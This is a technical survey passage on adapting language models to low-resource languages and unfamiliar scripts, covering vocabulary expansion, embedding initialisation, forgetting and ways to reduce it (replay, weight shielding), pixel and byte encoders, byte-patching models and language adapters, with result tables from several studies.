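Adding a token can also increase the number of tokens needed to represent a text. In common tokeniser software, added tokens take priority over the original merges. For example, a tokeniser might split "development" into "deve", "lop" and "ment", but split it into "de", "v", "elop" and "ment" after "elop" is added. Leaving out new tokens shorter than three characters raised FragMend's scores on Belebele by up to 15 points.

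### Where the new embeddings start

Suppose the old tokeniser splits a new token into $n$ pieces with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$. The usual starting value is their average:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Averaging the embeddings of a new token's pieces ignores their order, and it works poorly when the pieces are bytes. The Kannada letters ಕ (E0 B2 95) and ನ (E0 B2 A8) share two of their three bytes, so their averages differ by only a third of the difference between the embeddings of 95 and A8. The embeddings of most Kannada letters would start close together, and training would have to separate them.

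Tokens2Words and FragMend instead convert a hidden state into an embedding:

$$e_{\text{new}} = T_l\,h^{(l)}, \qquad T_l = \arg\min_{T^\top T = I}\ \sum_{t} \left\lVert T h_t^{(l)} - e_t \right\rVert^2$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of the last piece at the first layer $l$ where the model can write out the word. The matrix $T_l$ can rotate or reflect a vector but not stretch it. The method fits $T_l$ on the tokens $t$ already in the vocabulary, which have both a hidden state and an embedding. By layer $l$, attention has already combined the pieces in order, so the result keeps information that the average loses.

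After brief training of the new embeddings, Tokens2Words scored about 20 points higher than simpler starting values in several languages with non-Latin scripts, but plain averaging did best in Latin-script languages. Tokens2Words also gave weak results in languages that Qwen3 does not officially support. FragMend's advantage over averaging was large for Gujarati and Odia in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but modest in two smaller models.

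Churchill and Skiena added tokens to Llama 3.2 1B without any training. They gave each character missing from the model's vocabulary a single token and left the existing weights frozen. They then ran sentences in twelve languages through the model, once with the old tokens and once with the new ones, and measured the cosine similarity between the averaged final hidden states.

Averaging the pieces' embeddings gave the highest mean similarity, 0.81, with 0.98 for traditional Chinese, 0.73 for Tamil and 0.62 for Amharic. For Amharic, predicting the embedding from hidden states after the first layer gave a higher similarity, 0.77, which is consistent with the early layers combining the pieces.

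These figures are hard to interpret because, as Churchill and Skiena note, a model might also give similar hidden states to unrelated sentences. They did not test the model on any task. They also note that when the model generates text, probability is split between the new token for a character and the first byte of its old spelling, so a third option might be more likely than either. They suggest using the new tokens only for input.

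### Comparison with the original model

A model with new vocabulary can outperform one given a baseline initialisation without outperforming the unmodified model. Mehta and colleagues' full results on Belebele, the reading comprehension test, include both comparisons.

| Language | Original Qwen3-30B-A3B | With Tokens2Words | With FragMend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 90.6% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
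| Hindi | 80.9% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Gujarati | 79.6% | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| Odia | 81.9% | 73.0% | 63.0% |
| Burmese | 76.0% | 72.8% | 61.6% |
| Amharic | 53.7% | 48.6% | 47.6% |

Both methods lowered the score in all eleven languages tested on Belebele. The results were mixed on SIB-200, an easier test of topic classification. With FragMend, the Gujarati score rose from 82.8 to 83.9, while the Odia score fell from 86.0 to 78.5.

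The benefit of these expansions is therefore speed, and the gain is smaller than it could be. The FragMend model took 13% less time than the original to translate sentences into Odia and used about 11% fewer tokens. Using the new tokens wherever possible would have cut the number of tokens by 47%, but the model often produced the old ones instead.

The mapped embeddings also lose their advantage when the model generates text. In translation into Odia, the original model scored 38.0 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The model with averaged embeddings scored 36.9, and the one with Tokens2Words embeddings scored 35.6. Mehta and colleagues distrust such scores because the metric penalises valid synonyms. They also tried an AI judge, but it agreed poorly with human experts on Gujarati.

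The experiment shows that expanding a model's vocabulary with little further training can make it less accurate. This loss may not be inevitable, because Mehta and colleagues trained only the new embeddings, on a small amount of text, and the rest of the network never adjusted to the shorter sequences.

### Training more than the embeddings

Teklehaymanot, Yadeta and Nejdl (2026), in *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages*, added 30,000 tokens in the Ge'ez (Ethiopic) script to XLM-R and trained every weight. XLM-R is an older model that covers 100 languages and learned by filling in missing words. Tokens per word fell from 2.07 to 1.49 in Amharic and from 3.13 to 1.69 in Tigrinya. All 30,000 new embeddings started from the same vector, the average of the old vocabulary's embeddings.

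They tested each stage on finding names in Tigrinya text, and reported accuracy on words that the old tokeniser either could not represent or split into more pieces than the new one did.

| Model | Accuracy on these words |
|---|---|
| XLM-R | 94.6% |
| New tokens, random embeddings | 87.0% |
| New tokens, averaged embeddings | 87.6% |
| New tokens, averaged embeddings, continued pretraining | 95.7% |

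Adding new tokens without continued pretraining made the model worse, but with continued pretraining it scored 1.1 points above XLM-R. Teklehaymanot and colleagues did not give an unexpanded XLM-R the same extra training, so the gain may not come from the vocabulary. Accuracy rose nearly as much, by 0.85 points, on words that the old tokeniser split no more finely than the new one. Most of the improvement may therefore come from training on more Tigrinya text.

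In question answering, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 41.5% to 32.6% in Amharic and from 13.4% to 2.4% in Tigrinya, although the Tigrinya test had only 67 questions. Teklehaymanot and colleagues do not identify the cause. Mehta and colleagues' models also lost more in reading comprehension than in topic classification, so a developer who tests only on labelling tasks could miss these losses.

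In *Efficient Low-Resource Language Models Using Tokenizer Transfer*, Gren and Kurfalı (2026) did include a model with the old tokeniser. They replaced the whole vocabulary instead of extending it. They started with small models, each trained on about 100 megabytes of text in a single language. They then adapted each model to about 10 megabytes of another language, covering all 30 source-target pairings of English, Swedish, Danish, Estonian, Turkish and Scottish Gaelic.

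| Model | Loss per byte, target language | Correct choices in a grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the target language | 1.77 | 79.3% |
| Adapted, old tokeniser | 2.39 | 80.7% |
| Adapted, new tokeniser, averaged embeddings | 1.69 | 85.2% |
| Adapted, new tokeniser, embeddings matched through shared tokens | 1.68 | 85.5% |

With the new tokeniser, the adapted models clearly beat both alternatives. The two ways of initialising the embeddings gave almost the same result after training, so the starting values seem to matter less when training updates the whole model.

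The comparison still gives the new tokeniser some advantage, because every adapted model trained on about 3 million tokens, which is roughly 7 megabytes of text with the old tokeniser and 14 with the new one. All six languages use the Latin script, so the experiment does not test adaptation to an unfamiliar script.

### Why training on one language harms others

A model uses most of its weights for every language it handles. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the new text, meaning the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and $g_{\text{old}}$ the same for text in the old languages. A small training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$, which changes the loss on the old text by about

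$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients conflict, their dot product is negative and the old loss rises. Training on the new text alone cannot correct this, because its objective does not include the old loss.

This also explains why training only the new embeddings is safe. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) taught models invented words this way and found no forgetting on English Wikipedia text. English sentences still pass through the same weights as before, so the only possible harm is that the new tokens take a little probability from the old ones.

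In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) looked for the weights that cause the forgetting. They further trained models from four families on 40 million tokens, mainly Korean, and measured the rise in loss on English and code. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, loss rose by an average of 0.63 per token, so perplexity nearly doubled.

They then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time. Much of the damage came from the output embeddings, which the model compares with the last hidden state to score each possible next token. Freezing the output embedding weights that received the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five models, without making them worse at learning Korean. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings removed almost none.

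The explanation starts with the gradient for a token's output embedding $w_t$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $p_t$ the probability the model gives the token:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \begin{cases}(p_t - 1)\,h & \text{if } t \text{ is the next token}\\ p_t\,h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A token that never appears in the Korean text receives only the second kind of gradient. Every position pushes its embedding away from the current hidden state, and nothing pulls it back. Each push is tiny because $p_t$ is tiny, but Adam, the standard training algorithm, enlarges it. Apart from a separate term that slowly shrinks the weights, Adam's step is

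$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ its typical size. When the gradients keep pointing the same way, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are about equal in size, so the step is close to $\eta$ however small the gradients are. The constant $\epsilon$ could prevent this, but its usual value of $10^{-8}$ is too small.

Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings only, which made a typical update to them less than a thousandth of its former size. This reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% in seven models with up to 12 billion weights. On average, it did not impair the learning of Korean, although in one small model the benefit varied widely between random seeds.

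This mechanism should especially harm third languages. Text in Kannada usually includes some Latin letters and digits but hardly any Telugu or Thai, so little would stop the tokens for those scripts from drifting. This could partly explain why Llama-3.1-Swallow lost far more in Telugu than in English after its training on Japanese, but it is still a guess, because Han and colleagues measured forgetting only in English. The mechanism also does not explain a large part of the forgetting, some of which presumably comes from the shared weights in the rest of the network.

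### Ways to reduce forgetting

#### Replaying old text

Replay mixes some of the original kind of text into the new training data. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. In Han and colleagues' experiments, 1% replay cut forgetting by 28% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 38% in OLMo-2-1B. Combining replay with the larger $\epsilon$ raised the reductions to 80% and 74%.

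Gren and Kurfalı's models benefited from replay too. Subtracting their target-language results from their combined ones gives a rough loss per byte for the source language, which was about 1.2 before adaptation. Training on the target language alone raised it to 2.1 with the old tokeniser and 4.4 with the new one. Training on equal amounts of both languages limited it to about 1.3 with the old tokeniser and 2.4 with the new one. Replacing the vocabulary therefore made the models worse at the source language even with replay, which is a reason to add tokens and keep the old ones. Replay also raised the target-language loss slightly, from 1.68 to 1.78 with the new tokeniser.

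A developer has to decide how much old text to replay, and of what kind. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts both during training by replaying more from whichever sources the model is forgetting. This matched or beat carefully tuned fixed mixtures. The experiments covered subject areas, not languages, but the same method could protect Telugu while a model learns Kannada. The developer would need some Telugu text and would have to monitor the loss on it, because replaying only English would do little for Telugu.

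#### Shielding weights

Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, identified the weights that matter most for English and froze them before training. They ran 500 English examples through the model and scored each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal it receives:

$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

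Here $\theta_{ij}$ connects input feature $j$ to output feature $i$, and $X_j$ holds the values of feature $j$ over the examples. They added up the scores for each input feature and froze all the weights attached to the highest-scoring half, but kept the embeddings trainable.

They tested this on instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, an open model trained mostly on English, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each model on 200 million tokens of raw text in one of five languages: Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. They did not add new vocabulary, so the results concern further training alone. The table gives averages over the five languages for the 7-billion-weight model.

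| | Original | All weights trained | Randomly chosen half of matrices frozen | Shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions, English | 67.5% | 45.6% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| Chat answers preferred to GPT-4's, English | 32.6% | 10.4% | 17.6% | 27.0% |
| School mathematics, English | 79.6% | 60.8% | 67.7% | 75.2% |
| Safety tests, English | 85.1% | 79.7% | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| Reading comprehension, new language | 33.4% | 39.3% | 37.7% | 40.3% |
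| Translation into new language (chrF++) | 20.1 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 31.0 |

Shielding preserved most of the model's English abilities and did not hinder its learning of the new languages. Scoring the weights on English examples to choose which to freeze was important. When Yamaguchi and colleagues froze the same number of features at random, performance on the English chat and instruction tasks fell by 18% on average, compared with 6% for shielding and 34% for training all weights. An adapter method, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the original ones, also preserved English fairly well but learned little of the new languages.

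How much of the model to freeze depends on whether English or the new language matters more. In tests on Igbo, freezing more than about 40% of the weights improved English further, but the model began to learn less Igbo. Reading comprehension accuracy in the new languages was still only 40%, compared with 25% for guessing, so training on 200 million tokens did not make the model good at them.

#### Merging models

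Merging combines the weights of the adapted model with those of the original, for example by averaging them. The evidence for merging is weaker. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that earlier attempts at it largely failed to preserve chat and instruction following, but they did not test it themselves. Thede and colleagues found that their replay method did at least as well as merging. Han and colleagues tried a related repair, removing the shared part of the drift from the output embeddings after training, but it recovered less than 5% of the loss. The rest of the model seems to adjust to the drifting embeddings during training, so undoing the drift afterwards disrupts those adjustments.

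Preventing forgetting during training therefore looks better than repairing it later. These studies did not compare replay and shielding on the same language, so choosing between them is harder. Shielding needs only a few hundred English examples, and public instruction data worked as well as OLMo 2's own. But if the shielded weights are chosen using English examples, the model may still forget a third language, and Yamaguchi and colleagues tested only English and the target language. Replay can protect any language for which the developer has text.

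### Whether instruction following survives

Continued pretraining normally uses raw text, because instruction data is scarce in most low-resource languages. Raw text lacks the markers that separate a user's request from the model's answer, so the model gets no practice in following requests. When Yamaguchi and colleagues trained all the weights, the model became much worse at following instructions. Shielding preserved almost all of this ability in the 7-billion-weight model.

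Full training on only 20 million tokens of Igbo cut the share of English chat answers preferred to GPT-4's from 32.6% to 17.1%. Part of the problem was that models mixed languages. After freezing at random, 6.4% of answers to English requests contained text in the new language, compared with 1.0% after shielding. One model answered a question about caring for a wooden table in a mixture of English and Igbo.

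These tests measured whether the model could still follow instructions in English. Igbo speakers need it to follow instructions in Igbo, which is harder to test because few suitable benchmarks exist.

### Released models as case reports

Developers also release models adapted to a language or region. These can be much larger and better trained than research models, but they usually come without controls. For example, separating the effect of Llama-3.1-Swallow's extra Japanese text from that of its new instruction training would require a version with the same instruction training but no extra Japanese text.

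Cohere's small Tiny Aya model allows a closer comparison because its global and regional versions share a developer and a design. If a regional version scored higher in its own languages, that would show that the developer's whole recipe worked, but not whether the gain came from more text in those languages, less competition from other languages, or better instruction data. Scores in languages outside the region would be just as important because they would measure any loss from specialising.

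On a smaller scale, Rimal and Rimal (2026), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Adaptation in Comparable-Sized LLMs*, adapted Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B to Nepali in Latin letters, the usual form in Nepali text messages. They trained adapters amounting to about 1% of each model's weights on 9,000 instructions and answers. The whole project took less than 27 hours of computing on cheap graphics processors. None of the models wrote romanised Nepali before training, and all three did afterwards.

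The result shows that a small team can change the form of a model's output with little data, but not how much Nepali the models learned. Before training, the models received no example or explanation of the task, so some of the improvement may come from learning the expected format. The same program converted Devanagari into Latin letters for both the training and test texts, so scores on real messages could be lower.

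Rimal and Rimal tested the models only on romanised Nepali, so the study provides no evidence about forgetting in English or in Nepali written in Devanagari. A matching set of models trained on the same 9,000 examples in Devanagari would have shown whether Latin letters made the task easier.

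## Separate input encoders and tokenisers for unseen scripts

Adding tokens to a vocabulary requires training new embeddings, and usually the rest of the model too. A developer can instead keep the vocabulary and attach a small network that converts text in the unfamiliar script into vectors the language model can use. Other methods split text into the existing tokens differently, or replace tokens with groups of bytes.

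Three questions matter for all of these methods: whether the method changes the base model's weights, which could harm other languages; whether researchers tested the model's English afterwards; and whether the model can write the script or only read it. A new input encoder alone doesn't help the model write the script, because the model still writes with its old vocabulary.

### Reading text as images

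In *Overcoming Vocabulary Constraints with Pixel-level Fallback*, Lotz, Setiawan and colleagues (2025) attached an image-reading network to three small English-centred chat models. It translates a Hindi sentence into English as follows:

1. A program splits the sentence into words. Thai, written without spaces, needs a separate segmentation tool.
2. The program draws each word as a row of images, 24 by 24 pixels each, showing two neighbouring characters. "Happy" would become "Ha", "ap", "pp" and "py".
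3. A four-layer network with 92 million weights turns the images into vectors, combining information only within a word.
4. The network averages the vectors for each word and converts the result to the size of the language model's embeddings, so every word becomes one vector.
5. The language model reads an English instruction as ordinary tokens, followed by the word vectors, and writes the translation in English.

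The researchers trained the network on translated sentence pairs, at first with the language model frozen. They then trained both together, changing the language model through an adapter. The table gives chrF++ scores for translation into English.

| Model and source language | Original tokeniser | Added vocabulary | Byte network | Pixel network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M, Hindi | 53.2 | 48.3 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
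| SmolLM2-360M, Thai | 36.5 | 34.8 | 46.9 | 48.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, Hindi | 56.8 | 54.4 | 57.6 | 59.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, Thai | 40.4 | 39.4 | 50.2 | 52.1 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B), Hindi | 57.3 | 54.7 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B), Thai | 51.1 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 53.1 |

The byte network has the same design as the pixel network but reads each word as bytes instead of images. In Thai, it achieved more than 80% of the pixel network's gain in the two smaller models, so most of that gain seems to come from giving the model one trained vector per word rather than from the images. The images mattered more in Hindi. The comparison with added vocabulary puts that method at a disadvantage because its new embeddings started from random values.

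The results also depend on the second stage of training. While the two SmolLM2 models were still frozen, the pixel network scored only 43.8 and 51.8 on Hindi. Some of the later improvement may come from more training alone, but a frozen English model evidently can't make full use of the new vectors straight away. The main experiments tested translation into English, not whether the models kept their other English abilities. A developer could protect those abilities by switching the adapter off for English requests.

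A network trained for translation may not suit other tasks. Lotz and colleagues reused the network trained on Hindi when they fine-tuned the models to classify topics in ten languages written in Devanagari. Average accuracy rose from 40.1% to 65.1% in the smallest model and from 70.0% to 72.2% in the middle-sized one, but fell from 69.3% to 45.6% in Phi-3-mini. They suspect that the network had overfitted to translation.

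The effect on speed depends on the size of the language model. Training took about 18% longer with Phi-3-mini and 75% longer with the smallest model. Phi-3-mini then took only 26% to 40% as long to translate, because its input was much shorter (about a fifth as long in Hindi and Thai). The smallest model saved almost no time except in Thai.

#### Transfer between scripts

A network that processes letters as shapes might learn a new script faster if it has already been trained on a similar-looking one. To test this, Lotz and colleagues trained the network on Russian, Spanish or Thai, then briefly on Ukrainian. After 100 steps on Ukrainian, the smallest model scored 44.4 if the network had started with Russian, 29.8 with Spanish, 25.0 with Thai and 15.2 if the network had no earlier training.

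This does not isolate the effect of appearance, since Russian and Ukrainian share an alphabet and are closely related languages. The byte network, which gets no information about letter shapes, also reached 39.2 after training on Russian. A better test would use Kannada and Telugu, whose letters look alike but have different code points.

Another experiment used the older English model BERT, which replaces most Kannada and Telugu words with unknown-word tokens. With the pixel network, and with all of BERT's weights trained, its F1 score for finding names rose from 25.7 to 71.1 in Kannada and from 26.8 to 73.1 in Telugu. Training the network on Hindi first made almost no difference to the average over nine other Indian languages (64.1 without it, 64.4 with it). Even Marathi, which shares Hindi's script, did not benefit.

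Odia's score rose only from 23.8 to 24.6 with the pixel network, even though the network eliminated the unknown-word tokens that had made up 86% of BERT's input. Something other than the encoding must be limiting Odia in this test, perhaps scarce or unreliable labels. Multilingual mBERT averaged 70.9, against 65.2 for BERT with the pixel network, so access to the characters did not fully replace earlier training on the languages.

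### Borrowing a multilingual encoder

Unlike the pixel network, which starts untrained on any language, encoder injection uses a network already trained on the language. In *Languages Are Modalities*, Agarwal and Gupta (2025) used XLM-R to encode Khmer text for Llama 3.2 1B. One of their example sentences takes 16 Llama tokens in English and 104 in Khmer.

XLM-R encodes each Khmer sentence, and its outputs are averaged into a single vector of 768 numbers. For each English sentence, Llama processes a prompt that ends in a special token, and its final hidden state at that token is the target. A small network called a projector is trained on 100,000 sentence pairs to map each Khmer vector close to the target for the matching English sentence and away from the targets for other sentences. XLM-R and Llama stay frozen during this training.

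The system then expands the projected vector into eight vectors and inserts them after an English instruction. To teach Llama to use them, Agarwal and Gupta trained an adapter on 40,000 examples with English answers. Llama could still ignore the new vectors and guess from the instruction, so every third training step adds a penalty:

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = 0.05\,\max(0,\; L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{without}})$$

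The two losses measure how well Llama predicts the answer with and without the injected vectors. The penalty is above zero only when Llama does better without them.

In a test of matching Khmer sentences to their translations among 1,024 candidates, the full system ranked the correct translation first 45.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a version of Llama fine-tuned directly on Khmer tokens. This gap doesn't establish Agarwal and Gupta's conclusion that fragmented tokens are the main obstacle to understanding Khmer. XLM-R had already learned from Khmer text, so injection supplies knowledge of the language as well as a better encoding. The projector had also trained on this kind of matching, while the fine-tuned Llama had not.

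The advantage was smaller when the systems had to produce answers. On 500 tasks such as translating and summarising, an AI judge preferred injection to direct fine-tuning 45% of the time and the reverse 23% of the time. The rest were ties. On questions about a text, the figures were 39% and 25%.

Injection also lost details. A capacity of 30 megawatts became 1.5 kilowatts, 25 kilometres became 10 miles, and a fee of $50 became $5, though the fine-tuned Llama got the fee right. All eight vectors come from one averaged sentence vector, so they cannot restore a number lost in the averaging. Agarwal and Gupta describe an earlier system, LangBridge, that instead maps the encoder's hidden states to a short sequence of vectors, which might preserve more. LangBridge also needs only English training data.

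The adapter changes how Llama behaves, but Agarwal and Gupta did not test the model's English afterwards. All the answers were in English, so the method offers a way to read Khmer but not to write it.

### Grouping bytes into larger units

*When Tokenizers Fail* (August 2026) describes a way to feed bytes to a frozen model through a network that groups them into chunks aligned with words. Such networks usually need a lot of training text, and their chunks do not resemble the subword embeddings that the frozen model takes as input. The method therefore derives its starting byte embeddings from the model's subword embeddings. Training then moves each chunk's vector closer to a target computed from the subwords, and some training on part-of-speech labels helps the network find word boundaries.

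Across six languages, the method improved part-of-speech tagging by up to 13.3%. The training also used part-of-speech labels, so some of the gain may come from those labels rather than the chunks. Tagging tests only reading, so the result is not evidence that the model writes better. Freezing the base model should protect its English as long as English text still goes through the old tokeniser.

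#### Byte-patching models

Byte-patching models replace the tokeniser for both reading and writing. In the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), a small model reads the text and calculates how uncertain the next byte $x_i$ is:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

A new group of bytes, called a patch, begins wherever $H_i$ exceeds a set threshold. A byte that is hard to predict therefore starts a new patch, and the predictable bytes that follow, such as word endings, are added to it. A small encoder turns each patch into a vector, a large network processes the vectors, and a small decoder writes the output byte by byte.

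Working with bytes lets a model write any script in principle, but the model still has to learn the language. Zhang and colleagues' unpatched byte version of Qwen3.8 could copy text even in languages it could not write acceptably.

*Equity with Efficiency* (Lee, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) compared BLT with three tokenisers by training models with 1.5 billion weights on the same text in English and ten other languages, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Tamil. Parity-aware BPE chooses each merge to help the language it currently encodes worst. MYTE replaces UTF-8 with shorter byte codes for common parts of words. The table gives averages over languages. BLEU and chrF++ both measure overlap with a reference translation.

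| Method | Tokens or patches relative to English | Sentence inference | Translation from English (BLEU) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level BPE | 1.73 | 40.6% | 13.4 | 68 |
| Parity-aware BPE | 1.24 | 40.4% | 11.4 | 87 |
| MYTE | 1.23 | 42.5% | 14.8 | 300 |
| BLT | 2.87 | 36.3% | 10.8 | 160 |

BLT came last on six of the eight measures and second-last on the other two. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had too little training data in the low-resource languages. That may be part of the reason, but BLT was also weak in English, scoring 44.8% on sentence completion against 54.4% for byte-level BPE.

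BLT also treated languages least equally. Its patches depend on how well the small model predicts each byte, and that model is presumably less certain in languages it has seen less. A shortage of text can therefore cause fragmentation even without a fixed vocabulary.

In another comparison, from *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026), BLT scored slightly worse than a plain transformer on eight FLORES languages, averaging 2.023 bits per byte against 2.008. The difference is smaller than the reported variation between results, so it does not show that either model was better.

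#### Converting an existing model

Bolmo converts a trained model into one that processes text as patches of bytes. It keeps the model's main network, adds a byte encoder and decoder, and trains a boundary predictor to split text where the original tokeniser did. The main network stays frozen during this stage, but later training updates all the weights.

Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, examined a conversion of Qwen3-8B made this way and found that the model still fragmented text after the conversion removed its tokeniser. In 18 languages whose characters Qwen3 often splits, the converted model kept at least 97% of the original cuts. Across 17 languages in scripts of the Indian family, it used 6.2 times as many patches per code point as in English, compared with 6.1 times as many tokens before the conversion.

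Removing every cut inside a written character would reduce the ratio to 2.25, but UTF-8 makes character boundaries hard to find. Bolmo's predictor uses only one byte of lookahead. After a Devanagari consonant, the next code point may be a vowel sign that belongs to the same character or a letter that begins a new one. Both start with the byte E0, so the predictor cannot distinguish them.

Kim trained small predictors on a different encoding, which uses two bytes for these code points and puts the more informative byte first. The error rate in finding character boundaries fell from 8.76% to 0.06%. Reversing the two bytes gave an error rate of 8.62%, so the gain came from their order rather than from shortening the text. These predictors were not language models, so the experiment doesn't show whether finding boundaries more accurately would improve a model's answers.

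A model could also learn to read and write bytes through an added encoder and decoder. *KazByte* (Akylzhanov, 2026) proposes attaching these to a frozen Qwen2.5-7B, then training only Qwen's attention weights on Kazakh. The March 2026 paper describes the design but reports no results.

### Cutting text differently with the same vocabulary

Sometimes a vocabulary contains useful tokens that the tokeniser fails to use. The German word "Rathaus" (city hall) consists of "Rat" and "haus". A BPE tokeniser trained mostly on English joins "t" and "h" early, so it cannot split the word there even if both parts are in the vocabulary. *LangMAP* (Meister, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the vocabulary but chooses the split separately for each language.

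LangMAP estimates the probability $\phi_\ell(v)$ of every token $v$ in each language $\ell$. For a given text, it finds the split with the highest probability in each language:

$$\mathbf{v}_\ell = \arg\max_{\mathbf{v}} \prod_t \phi_\ell(v_t)$$

LangMAP then uses whichever of these splits has the highest probability overall. This picks the language automatically, so LangMAP needs language labels only when estimating the probabilities.

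Choosing the language automatically gave the same accuracy on a grammar test as using the true language. Meister and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B on Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian, Arabic and Hindi together, with three random seeds each, and the two accuracies matched in all 30 combinations of model, language and seed. In a separate test with twelve languages, LangMAP identified the language from a single word 88.8% of the time and from eight words every time. The twelve did not include pairs as close as Hindi and Marathi, which would be harder to tell apart.

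The new splits helped very little. In models trained on one language at a time, only one of nine comparisons with the original tokeniser showed a significant gain in grammar accuracy, from 95.3% to 96.4% for Qwen in Hungarian. Bits per byte got worse in every language tested. Adding 16,000 tokens to Qwen's vocabulary improved bits per byte in all five languages, from 0.653 to 0.595 in Hindi.

LangMAP helps even less with poorly covered scripts. Qwen2.5's vocabulary has 67 Devanagari tokens, only one of them longer than a character, and 28 Tamil tokens, all single characters. LangMAP can therefore do little except split words into characters. The model can still write with its original tokens, but LangMAP adds no new ones.

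The researchers did test English after training an adapter and the embeddings on text that was 20% English. Qwen's accuracy on the English part of Belebele fell from 57.3% to 49.8% with LangMAP, 49.9% with the original tokeniser and 48.1% with the added tokens. Since guessing would give 25%, the model lost about a quarter of its advantage over chance with each tokeniser. The further training must have caused most of this loss, despite the adapter and the English text. Training the embeddings may have contributed, as it did in Han and colleagues' models.

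## Language adapters and separately trained expert models

Continued pretraining causes forgetting because it changes weights that the model already uses for languages it learned earlier. An alternative is to give each language some weights of its own and leave the shared ones fixed. These weights form a module, which can range from a small adapter to a complete copy of the model.

### Competition for shared weights

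Sharing weights across languages improves performance up to a point, because many languages have words and grammar in common. Beyond that point, each added language tends to lower performance in those the model already covers, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

Performance declines as a model is trained on more languages, partly because a fixed training budget leaves less text for each one. *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) controlled for this by training models on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages, with longer training on the larger sets so that every model saw the same number of examples in each of the original 13. Performance still fell as the number of languages grew, so the languages must interfere with one another in the shared weights.

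Estimates of the effect's size vary widely. *ATLAS* (2025), which fits a formula to many training runs, finds that the capacity a model needs grows only slowly with the number of languages (an exponent of 0.11) and that languages also help each other. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studies a narrower task, converting informal spelling to standard spelling, and reports a fall of about 40% by twelve languages, even though the total amount of training text grew.

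Adding languages to a model's training can worsen its performance on the original languages, but a new script does not seem to increase this loss. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) describes models that read text as images and train on a fixed amount of data per language. Adding languages in new scripts reduced performance on the original four languages about as much as adding languages in familiar scripts. A larger model recovered all of the lost performance.

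The competition is probably not a hard limit either. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model needs to keep languages well organised grows only with the logarithm of their number. Real models fall short of this because of their data and training.

### What a frozen base guarantees

Let $W_0$ be a frozen weight matrix and $m_\ell$ the module for language $\ell$. A layer with a module computes

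$$h = W_0x + \delta\, m_\ell(x)$$

where $\delta$ is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. With every module off, each layer computes exactly what it did before, so the model gives the same output as the original in every language. Replay and shielding only reduce forgetting, whereas this rules it out. The guarantee requires the developer to store the module separately, because adding it into $W_0$ changes the base. If the module came with a new tokeniser or new embeddings, the developer also has to switch back to the old ones.

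The guarantee does not cover the model's behaviour with the module on. A Kannada module can make English worse, so the system has to identify the language of each input and choose the right module. This is hard for languages that share a script, such as Hindi and Marathi, and for mixed text. If a Kannada message contains English words and the system picks one module per message, the English words pass through the Kannada module too.

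Separate weights also limit transfer between related languages. A module trained only on Hindi learns nothing from Marathi text. This matters most for languages with little text, which have the most to gain from their relatives. Many languages may have no module. *Efficient Test Time Adapter Ensembling for Low-resource Language Varieties* (2021) notes that AdapterHub, a public collection of adapters, covered only about 50 languages at the time, and that adapters are unreliable for regional varieties.

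### Adapters for new languages and scripts

The best-known early system is MAD-X, which Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, built on the multilingual model XLM-R. It puts a small network into every layer:

$$\text{adapter}(h, r) = U\,\max(0,\, D h) + r$$

The matrix $D$ reduces the 768 numbers in $h$ to 384, the function sets negative values to zero, and $U$ expands the result back to 768 numbers. The adapter then adds these to $r$, the output of the layer's feed-forward network.

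A developer trains a separate language adapter for each language on raw text in that language, keeping XLM-R frozen. To teach the model a task such as finding names, the developer places a task adapter on top of the English language adapter and trains it on labelled English examples. Replacing the English language adapter with the Quechua one then lets the model do the task in Quechua without any labelled Quechua text. Together, the added parts have about 3% as many weights as XLM-R.

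The researchers tested every pairing of 16 languages as source and target. The average F1 score for finding names was 32.6 for XLM-R, 35.2 after training the whole model further on the target language, and 38.2 with MAD-X. XLM-R's pretraining data did not include eight of the languages, but it did include the scripts they use.

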